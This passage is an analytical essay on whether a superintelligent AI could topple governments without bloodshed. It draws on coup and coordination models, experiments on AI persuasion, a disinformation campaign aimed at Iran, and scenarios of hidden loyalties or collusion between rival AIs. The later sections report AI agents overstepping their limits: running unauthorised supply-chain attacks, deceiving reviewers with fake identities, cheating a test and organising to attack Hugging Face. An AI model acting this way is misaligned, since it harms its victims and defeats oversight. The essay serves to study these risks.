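Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives the fullest account of why armed men hold back in a crisis, as they did in Leipzig, Lisbon and Moscow. Singh, a political scientist who studies militaries, spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups and assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. The book's main example is Ghana, according to Kenneth Anderson (2016), who recommended it on the website Lawfare.

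Singh treats a coup as a coordination game among soldiers. An officer who hears that a coup has begun can't easily find out whether it is winning, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is for him to choose the wrong side. Each officer therefore tries to predict what the others will do. According to a review in Australian Outlook, victory for Singh depends less on firepower or popularity than on making success look inevitable. The plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". Officers who don't want to be on the losing side then join too, which makes the plotters' claim true.

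The formula for $c$ applies here too, but staying loyal can also be dangerous. An officer who backs the old government to the end may lose his career or his life if the coup succeeds. This raises $G$, the gain from joining compared with staying out, and makes armies more prone to sudden collapse than crowds of civilians. But for a man with no future under the new government, $G$ may be negative, in which case no amount of confidence in the coup will make him join it. The Portuguese political police were probably in this position.

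Singh finds that coups succeed more often when the plotters can project control, and that success correlates strongly with their rank. Generals can call their subordinates to a meeting and present the coup as settled, while sergeants can't. But rank isn't enough. The Moscow plotters of 1991, to whom Singh gives a chapter, held high rank, but Yeltsin was free to show everyone that the outcome was still undecided.

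Something similar happened in Turkey in July 2016. Rebel soldiers made a presenter on state television read out a statement that the army had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel through a video call on a journalist's phone and asked people to go into the streets. By morning the coup was failing. More than 200 people died in the attempt. The call shows how quickly a government can undo plotters' efforts to make a coup look inevitable if its leader is alive, free and able to reach an audience.

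### What a superintelligence could change

In these models, a superintelligence working against a government could lower the perceived risk of joining the opposition, change people's beliefs about each other, and choose the moment to act. Whether it would be persuasive enough to do so is an empirical question outside the scope of these models.

To lower the risk, it might warn organisers before the police arrive or help them communicate undetected. It could also change the other half of the ratio by promising officers amnesty and their current jobs under the next government. But these promises would come from a foreign power, and an officer would have to believe that this power would keep its word once it no longer needed him.

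Changing officers' beliefs about each other seems more promising, because those beliefs are so hard to check in an army. An officer who would refuse an order to fire if his colleagues refused can't ask them, since the question itself may be treason. Suppose a system could talk to thousands of officers separately, keep each conversation secret, and collect promises of the form "I'll refuse if at least 60 percent of the others do". Once it had enough compatible promises, it could tell everyone to act.

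With the original thresholds in Kuran's example, the protest stops at one person. But nine of the ten would be willing to protest if all nine went out together, because each would then see at least 80 percent of the population beside them. An intermediary that everybody trusted could increase the protest from 10 to 90 percent of the population without changing anyone's threshold.

The difficulty is getting officers to trust such a message. It could come from their own security service, which may be using it to find disloyal officers. Even an officer who believes that a foreign superintelligence sent it knows that the sender wants him to think the others have agreed. The list of promises would also be about the most valuable thing the secret police could steal.

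Public action can be more convincing than private assurances. In Bueno de Mesquita's (2010) model, a revolutionary vanguard commits public violence, which people use to judge whether an uprising is worth joining. The violence affects turnout only through the information it conveys. A bloodless plan would need a peaceful substitute, such as a strike that visibly stops the trains. A fabricated video of a huge crowd would be easier to produce, but people who know that AI can fabricate crowds have less reason to believe any video, including a real one.

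Timing matters because a failed attempt can make the next one harder. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack a government repeatedly. Once it has survived the first attack, everybody knows that it isn't among the weakest, and knows that everybody else knows this. There is then always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. New private information can make another attack possible, but the larger the failed attack was, the more new information people need. A plotter who can wait might use the quiet period to let doubts about the government build up, but a holder of superintelligence who is in a hurry may not have that option.

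Failure doesn't always discourage people. In an extension of the same model, people learn roughly how many others took part in an earlier attack, and a large turnout can lead to a larger one. That is closer to what happened in East Germany after the Leipzig march. A superintelligence would have to judge whether a failed attempt would discourage people or draw in more of them. In the model, a government's strength may predict whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts.

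### The government can use the same methods

So far the government has done nothing but wait. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, gives it a way to fight back. As in the global game, it falls if enough people rise up, and people are unsure how strong it is. But now it can secretly pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger. Each person's signal becomes

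$$x = \theta + a + \text{error}$$

where $a$ is the amount of manipulation.

Propaganda can work in the model even though people are fully rational and know that the government produces it. They discount what they see, but they don't know how much to discount it. A government that is going to fall anyway has no reason to produce propaganda, and a very strong one hardly needs it. The governments that manipulate most are those just strong enough to survive, and they do it to look like stronger ones. A person who sees signs of strength therefore can't tell which kind of government produced them.

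Edmond's results favour the government in some cases and its opponents in others. If the number of information sources is fixed and each becomes precise enough, the government becomes harder to overthrow, because people put more weight on signals that it can shift. If the number of sources grows and the government must spend resources to control each one, it becomes easier to overthrow, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. That exception is worrying here because an AI system that could monitor and answer every channel at once would provide such economies of scale.

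*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) models a regime's defender who can commit in advance to any policy for informing people. The best policy is to tell some people the truth about the government's strength and others a slightly higher figure. People then can't be sure what their neighbours have heard, which disrupts coordination more than any public announcement would. A government with a capable AI could send such messages to each citizen. But real governments would find it hard to commit to a fixed policy, so the result probably overstates what they could achieve.

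A government could also shift these quantities in its own favor. In the earlier example with a shared estimate of 0.5, propaganda that raised the estimate to 0.6 would lower the borderline strength from 0.5 to about 0.34, provided people took it at face value. If a superintelligence cut $c$ from 0.6 to 0.3, the government could return the borderline to its original level by making punishment harsh and likely enough to restore $c$ to 0.6.

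A government defending itself could also build on what it already has. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes how Ethiopia's government already works through officials, activists, influencers, supporters abroad and state media, and how it could add AI to this network without replacing the people in it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) considers tools that use AI to coordinate real people's online posts. These tools would empower grassroots movements only if they were available to them on the same terms as to rich and powerful groups, and the paper finds that the commercial systems are built to prevent this. A foreign holder of superintelligence could perhaps supply movements with the tools, but the government would still own the telephone networks and police files, and would usually know better how loyal its officers were.

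In Alexander's example China is only three months behind, so its government would probably have a very capable AI of its own. The models can't predict whether a three-month lead in AI would outweigh the incumbent's advantages. *AI 2027* avoids this question by having the Party's AI systems turn against the Party.

### What the models leave out

These models don't track deaths, so a cascade that succeeds after a massacre counts as the same outcome as a peaceful one. The cost $c$ may include the risk of getting shot, but the government never decides whether to shoot. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) comes a little closer to the real decision. A policymaker sees how many people are attacking and chooses whether to hold on or give up, and holding on becomes less attractive as the crowd grows. The regime then falls because someone chooses to give up, as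 happened in Leipzig and Lisbon. But a ruler who expects prison or execution after losing power might prefer to fight even when he is likely to lose.

The global game also assumes that only those who attack share in the gain. This may be about right for an officer hoping for a post in the new government, but not for most citizens, who will live under that government whether or not they protested and so have a reason to let others take the risk. Kuran avoids this problem by supposing that people protest for reputation and honesty, motives the global game leaves out.

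The models also leave out organisation. Somebody has to feed the strikers, negotiate with the generals and run the ministries the next morning. Thresholds are convenient to simulate, and Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that commentators overlooked important things when they moved from such theories to talk of "Twitter revolutions" in the Arab Spring. The models stop when the government falls, so they don't distinguish a new regime from a new general. They also don't distinguish a domestic opposition from a foreign power.

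Perhaps the most serious problem is that nobody has measured $\theta$ or $c$ for a real government, so anyone can fit the models to any outcome afterwards. Some evidence suggests that information affects turnout. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research which found that the spread of social media increased protest in Russia, and that mobile phone coverage increased it in African countries during economic downturns. These findings are about how many people protested, and the Russian government survived the protests.

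## Changing minds at scale: what AI persuasion has been shown to do

How far a superintelligence could shift people's expectations depends partly on how persuasive it would be. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander predicts superhuman persuasion because he considers charisma an ordinary skill, which some people learn from fewer conversations than others. He argues that a system that learns everything else quickly should learn this quickly too. He thinks people who expect AI to invent starships but stay awkward in conversation are too influenced by 1960s science fiction.

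Even a system that only matched the best humans would be formidable, since it could combine Bill Clinton's charm with Otto von Bismarck's cunning. But Alexander sees no reason for persuasive skill to stop at the human level. If a law of nature capped running speed at 15 miles per hour, he writes, many athletes would reach that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt stands out from everyone else, which suggests that the record depends on how many humans there are rather than on a physical limit. Clinton stands out in the same way, so it would be a strange coincidence if he had reached the limit of charisma. Alexander imagines one, two or three more steps along a line that runs from the coolest kid in school through a really good salesman to Steve Jobs, rather than hypnosis.

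This is a good reason to doubt that the best human is the best possible persuader, but it doesn't show how much better a persuader could be. Running is also a misleading comparison because Bolt's time depends almost entirely on Bolt, while a persuader's success also depends on the listener. If a listener has good reasons for his opinion, someone twice as charismatic as Clinton might be no more able than Clinton to change it.

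Alexander and his co-authors debated whether to include superhuman persuasion in *AI 2027*, and he thinks the scenario would change little without it. That seems right, because China's own AI carries out most of the coup there. But his broader claim about bloodless regime change also has to cover governments whose AI is loyal, and persuasion would matter much more against them.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

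*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to change their view, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

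Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by about 8 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by nearly 11. Techniques that sound cleverer, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims the model made best predicted success, and each extra claim predicted a further shift of about 0.3 points.

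The models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. This advantage is less settled than the finding about personal tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 4,829 participants, in which written messages alone changed opinions, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

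Bigger models were more persuasive, but large increases in computing power brought only small gains. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much in training adds 1.6 points. If that trend held, adding ten points through scale alone would take about two million times as much. Training a model specifically to persuade was more efficient. The researchers built a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. If the same holds for future systems, the leading state won't be the only one with a persuasive AI.

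Combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinion by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims the AI made in such conversations were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

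### Against debate champions

These experiments mostly compared AI systems with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 members of the British public had text conversations with an AI system or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the conversations covered ten British policy questions. The baseline was a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

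| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI was still more persuasive. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

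On this evidence, AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in text, as Alexander expected. Its advantage seems to come from the length and speed of its replies rather than from charisma. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

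The 56 debaters showed no measurable differences in persuasiveness in the statistical model. This hints that persuasive skill varies little between people and that few are exceptionally good at it. The evidence is weak, because each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to reveal modest differences, and typed arguments about British policy leave little room for charisma. A superintelligence might find better arguments, but the advantage measured so far comes from making more of them. That advantage would probably shrink in a phone call with a general, because the AI could make its arguments only at the speed of speech.

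The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the 2026 experiments a median of ten months later, when 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them decide how much of it to donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. When participants got another pound four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

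Chatbots persuade people less when they already support a side. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase lasted a month. In a similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the effect was in double digits. Two or three points is still a lot for a campaign, since political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But an army officer's loyalty to the state he has served for 20 years is probably closer to party loyalty than to an opinion about psychedelics, and may be harder to change than either.

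### PRISONBREAK

In 2025, a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X used AI-generated material to urge Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) at the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that studies digital threats, investigated the network in *We Say You Want a Revolution* and named it PRISONBREAK. They think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one most likely ran it, but they couldn't prove this.

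The operators created the accounts in 2023 and left them almost silent until January 2025. When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the network posted videos of alleged unrest. Two days later it told people to withdraw their money and posted apparently AI-generated footage of a queue at a bank. It forged a BBC Persian report that officials were fleeing the country. From 20 June it urged Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening and shared videos of neighbourhoods apparently doing so. Some were days-old clips from unrelated accounts, and others had chanting dubbed onto them. Most of this material focused on how weak the regime was and how many others were already protesting, more than on why the regime was bad. In a coordination game, beliefs about the regime's weakness and other people's participation matter most.

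On 23 June Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. While the strikes were still going on, one account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate. The speed suggests that the operators knew about the attack in advance. Half an hour after the video was posted, the network began telling the people of Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them that the area was safe. International news outlets republished the video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

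No crowd came to free the prisoners, and security forces took control of the site that afternoon. Most of the posts calling people to the prison got few views and almost no engagement, though one with a professionally edited video reached 46,000 views. The balcony videos got between 20,000 and 60,000 each. A fake protest song with AI-generated versions of three well-known Iranian singers got 466 views on YouTube. Even the larger counts are tiny for a country of about 90 million, and they probably overstate the interest, because the operators posted into large groups and may have paid for promotion. View counts also don't show how many viewers were in Iran, which blocks X. The clearest success Fittarelli and colleagues found was fooling journalists.

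PRISONBREAK is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The work was often clumsy. In the song video, for example, a man walks backwards and a singer's neck tattoo appears and disappears. The operation also relied on posts, when conversation may work better. A more capable system would easily fix these problems, but it would have more trouble persuading people to walk up to a guarded prison that had been bombed within the past hour. The operation was also not bloodless, since it accompanied an air strike that killed 80 people, according to the Iranian authorities.

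### From opinions to disobedience

The people in the experiments had agreed to talk. In the 2025 and 2026 studies they were earning money for it, and in Lin and colleagues' study, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a survey, most people won't spend a quarter of an hour arguing about politics with a stranger. A rough way to see how much this matters is to write the average change in a country's opinion as

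$$\Delta = r \times e \times k$$

where $r$ is the share of people who have the conversation, $e$ is the immediate effect on each of them, and $k$ is the share of the effect that remains when it is needed. If a tenth of the population talks to the AI and each person moves by 13 points, average opinion moves by 1.3 points. Ten months later, with about 15 percent of the effect left, the change is 0.2 points.

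A plotter who acts within days would lose little of the effect to forgetting. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work. That leaves $r$ as the main obstacle. They point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, and that whoever supplies a chatbot can decide which positions it will argue for. A holder whose chatbot was popular in the rival country would therefore already have an audience there. But governments that fear this can block foreign chatbots, and China already blocks ChatGPT.

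Nobody argued for the other side in the experiments, but a government under attack would, using its own capable AI, the schools and the evening news. It would also warn people about the source. Labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't reduced its effect in tests. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions and found that it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A censor would therefore do better to call the chatbot an enemy agent than to call it a machine, and the accusation would be true if a foreign power were running it to bring down the government.

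Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act on it. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can get people to sign petitions and give money. It also found that the effects on opinion and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which change opinions best, are less effective at producing political action. The donation experiment is more encouraging for a would-be persuader, but participants could lose at most a pound, while an officer who disobeys could lose his life.

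He may only need to be confident that enough others will disobey too, even if his own opinion stays the same. None of these experiments tried to change what people expect their colleagues to do at great personal risk.

### A few well-placed people

A defender of Alexander's argument can reply that a superintelligence would do better to target a few powerful people than mass opinion. In Leipzig and Moscow, a handful of officials and commanders decided the outcome. A superintelligence could spend months on the 50 people whose orders would matter on the day of the regime change. It would have less trouble getting their attention, since it could approach each of them as a friend, a business contact or a mistress. It could offer money as well as arguments.

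The experiments don't establish an upper limit on what this kind of effort could achieve. The finding that tailoring adds less than half a point comes from models that knew only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and at most nine facts such as age and party. A hostile intelligence service might know about an officer's gambling debts and which colleague got the promotion he wanted. The 2026 experiments also suggest that deceiving people is easy, because participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A system that could lie this freely would be well suited to bluffing officers in the way Singh describes. But an officer deciding whether to commit treason would have much more reason to check what he was told than the participants did.

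Working on officials also carries a risk that mass persuasion doesn't. A voter who isn't convinced closes the window, but an officer who isn't convinced may report the conversation. Suppose that each approach has a 2 percent chance of ending in a report, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 officers reports it is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The 2 percent figure is made up, and a superintelligence might lower it by choosing its targets well and raising the subject slowly. It might also sound out officers without revealing what it wanted. But a government that learns of one approach can warn everyone else, change the guard around the capital and make fake approaches to test who responds.

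The experiments used participants from the general public, so they provide no direct evidence on persuading officials, but the Iranian case provides a little. Fittarelli and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalists Jack Poulson and Lee Fang into Persian-language advertisements aimed at members of Iran's security and intelligence agencies, nuclear scientists, and their relatives abroad. The advertisements were apparently an attempt to recruit for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In a related campaign, an advertisement with a picture of a baby led to an online form that encouraged Iranians to help overthrow their government. It last ran about a week before the war. Somebody evidently thought officials and scientists worth approaching this way, but the Citizen Lab's account doesn't include how many of them replied.

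Intelligence services recruit officials in hostile states, so some officials can be won over. But most of these recruits pass on secrets, which they can do covertly for years while keeping their jobs. An officer who refuses an order to clear a square of protesters has to do it in front of his men, without knowing whether they will back him.

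## Turning a state's own computers and AI systems against it

If a government uses drones to clear protesters from a square, an attacker only needs the software that flies them to stop obeying, and no longer has to persuade an officer to refuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a coup that relies on this. By the time the protests begin, China's AI has been working inside the army and advising the government for about two years.

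Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would free a ruler from depending on people who can refuse orders. It would also give a foreign attacker an opening, because the government would rely on the obedience of a few AI models instead of thousands of people, and might have no one to turn to if those models failed.

A state's computers and AI systems could be turned against it in three ways. In an *intrusion*, an outsider breaks into the systems. With a *hidden loyalty*, a supplier or insider has built a system to serve someone else, and it behaves well until a critical moment. In a *separate bargain*, the AI has goals of its own and makes a deal with the rival's AI to betray its owner.

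| Condition | Intrusion | Hidden loyalty | Separate bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Enough of the security forces run on machines the attacker can reach | Those machines run the tampered models | The AI controls the forces and also guards its own data centres |
| Shared weakness | Many systems have the same flaws | Many systems descend from one tampered model | Copies of one AI run most of the systems |
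| No fallback | Crews can't disconnect the machines and carry on by hand | No trustworthy older system is ready to take over | Officials can't run the forces without the AI |
| Secrecy | Defenders don't notice the intruder in time | The loyalty passes every test and survives retraining | The AI hides both its goals and its dealings with the rival |

### How much has to fail

Forethought judges that current military systems aren't autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to make a coup possible. Police with rifles and radios could still clear a crowd from a square even if the country lost every data centre. But an attacker might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

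A state might be vulnerable even if it relies on AI only for advice. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and make it tell all of them at once that a coup has broad support in the military and is already settled. This would be a software version of what Singh calls "making a fact". An officer has good reason to distrust a secret message from a foreign power, but this one would come from a source he uses every day. He could still call a friend in another unit to check, so the deception would have to work quickly.

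The danger also depends on how alike the systems are. Suppose the security forces rely on ten systems, an attacker has a 30 percent chance of taking over any one of them, and the government falls if it loses at least six. If the systems fail independently, the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k}\approx 0.05$$

If all ten systems have the same flaw, so that an attack that works on one works on all, the chance of losing all ten is 30 percent. The numbers are invented, but Forethought gives a reason to expect shared flaws. If one AI project is far better than the others at designing weapons, its models may design most of a country's military systems, and if rushed, they may reuse the same software everywhere. But with ten independent systems, the chance of losing at least one is 97 percent, so a government that chose variety would have to get used to small breaches.

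If its computers fail, a government can keep working only if it still has people who can do the work by hand. Britain had a modest test of this in November 2026, when an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, its biggest-spending ministry, led officials to take a range of services offline. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that pensions and benefits went out as normal. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government hasn't named the tools or the attackers, or said whether the attackers tried to stop the payments. The ministry did keep doing its main job without several of its services, but this is weak evidence that it could have withstood a determined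 attempt to stop it.

An attacker who wants to avoid deaths can't switch everything off, because power cuts kill people in hospitals and armed units that lose contact with their commanders may start shooting. A bloodless attack would have to disable the forces that protect the government and leave most other things running, which takes much finer control than sabotage.

### Breaking in from outside

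The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. It couldn't finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on computers that control physical equipment. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

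Nobody was defending these networks, and setting off alarms didn't count against the models. AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI has since built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI gave the models an objective and left them to work out how to achieve it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price,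 a thousand attacks would cost $168,000, so money wouldn't hold a government back.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections. No security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

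Other tests of GPT-6 Astra had mixed results. OpenAI concluded that the model meets the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, after the model found previously unknown ways past the defences of a web browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, in which the model improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category.

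The pace of improvement matters more to Alexander's argument than any single score, because he is writing about a system that doesn't exist yet. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. By May, the newest models had substantially exceeded that trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

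AI agents have also got into real government systems. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read files that weren't public. The breach was embarrassing for the government, but access to a statistics portal doesn't give an intruder command over anyone.

To disarm a state, an attacker would have to break into many different kinds of networks, some with no outside connection, while professionals looked for it. It would then have to keep its access to all of them until it was ready to strike, and strike them all at once, because a government that notices one break-in can start disconnecting the rest. No published test comes close to this. A superintelligence might manage it, but the results so far mainly show that AI can do the early parts of such an operation cheaply and without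 human help.

### Loyalty to someone else

Forethought compares an AI system with a hidden loyalty to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. It thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely to arrange this, but a foreign adversary could too. One tampered model could be enough, because a government might run its whole AI workforce on copies and descendants of it.

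Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considers the deception in current systems basic and easy to discover, and thinks that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model takes so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. But later, in October 2025, AISI said its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from, may be easier than people had believed. Even so, making a model serve a foreign government intelligently for years is much harder than making it misbehave on cue.

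It isn't clear whether hiding such a loyalty will get easier or harder. Forethought expects AI systems to take over most of the work of developing AI, which would leave fewer people in a position to notice tampering. A disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the next one, so an army that carefully inspected the systems it bought would be doing so years too late to catch the original tampering. Inspectors with weaker AI than the supplier's would be at a further disadvantage. Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, suppose that developers can learn to read an AI system's reasoning, and that those who can spot disloyal thoughts in general could also spot loyalty to a particular person.

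Countries that buy their AI from the leading state are the most exposed. China is unlikely to run its police on American models, so America would need an insider in a Chinese laboratory or a way to corrupt the data used to train Chinese models. A small country with no AI industry might have to buy from abroad. Hidden loyalties would therefore work best against customers, who are often allies, much as the covert operations in O'Rourke's data worked best against weak, friendly states.

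The foreign power can't safely test whether the target's AI models are still secretly loyal to it, because every test risks exposing the loyalty. The target also keeps retraining and replacing its models, so the foreign power might plan a coup around a loyalty that had disappeared two updates earlier.

### An AI that changes sides

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the disloyalty of China's AI comes from faulty training, and nobody plants it. The Chinese leaders suspect that an earlier model has the same problem the Americans found in theirs. Slowing down to fix it would put them further behind, so they pick a remedy that seems likely to work and carry on. When the Americans later offer to prove that the newer model is disloyal if they can inspect it, the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. This seems realistic, because it is hard for leaders to act on even a true warning when it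 comes from a state that wants to overthrow them.

The bargain also needs a channel for negotiation and a way to enforce it. At the summit in the scenario, the Americans wear earpieces and the Chinese carry laptops connected to their model, so both governments have already put their AI systems in the same negotiation. The new treaty-enforcing chips can enforce the bargain once they make up a large majority, even if some old chips remain, because anyone who wanted to break the treaty by attacking the other country would first have to win a civil war at home.

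If the American AI were also disloyal, the two systems could betray both governments by agreeing on terms that suited neither country and giving both the same reassuring but misleading account. A holder that hoped to win through the disloyalty of a rival's AI would first have to be sure of its own, and in the scenario some of the researchers who built the American AI are not sure that it is loyal.

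Nobody has seen two rival AI systems make such a deal. It would require them to exceed their orders and organise among themselves without permission, and events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether AI agents do either.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release by giving it a simulated security job with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits plain, the model still occasionally completed attacks. It often asked for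 permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. In its view, the main limitation of the results is that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Militaries wouldn't want a weapon that behaved like this, but GPT-6 Astra was overdoing a task its user had set, not working for anyone else. It also deceived people who were checking its work, which bears more directly on betrayal because a disloyal system would need to do the same.

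The evidence on organising comes from OpenAI, which in July 2026 had tens of thousands of agents working separately on a very difficult cyber test. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy. When the agent that created the board was running out of computing power, it handed its work to a successor that had more, and the successor assigned jobs to the others. Greenblatt (2026) recounts that they used the board to help each other cheat, and within four hours had a cheat that worked on the whole test. Some 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were behind it.

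Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed this incident over six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra has since written on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

The incident makes it harder to dismiss the idea of AI systems conspiring, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone joined an operation that nobody had ordered. It still differs greatly from the bargain in the scenario. The agents came from one company and had the same test to pass, so they had little to bargain over. They also left a record that outsiders could read, whereas the Chinese AI in the scenario has to hide its plans from its own government for about two years. A more capable system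 might be better at hiding, but the July incident is no evidence of that.

### The case for the defence

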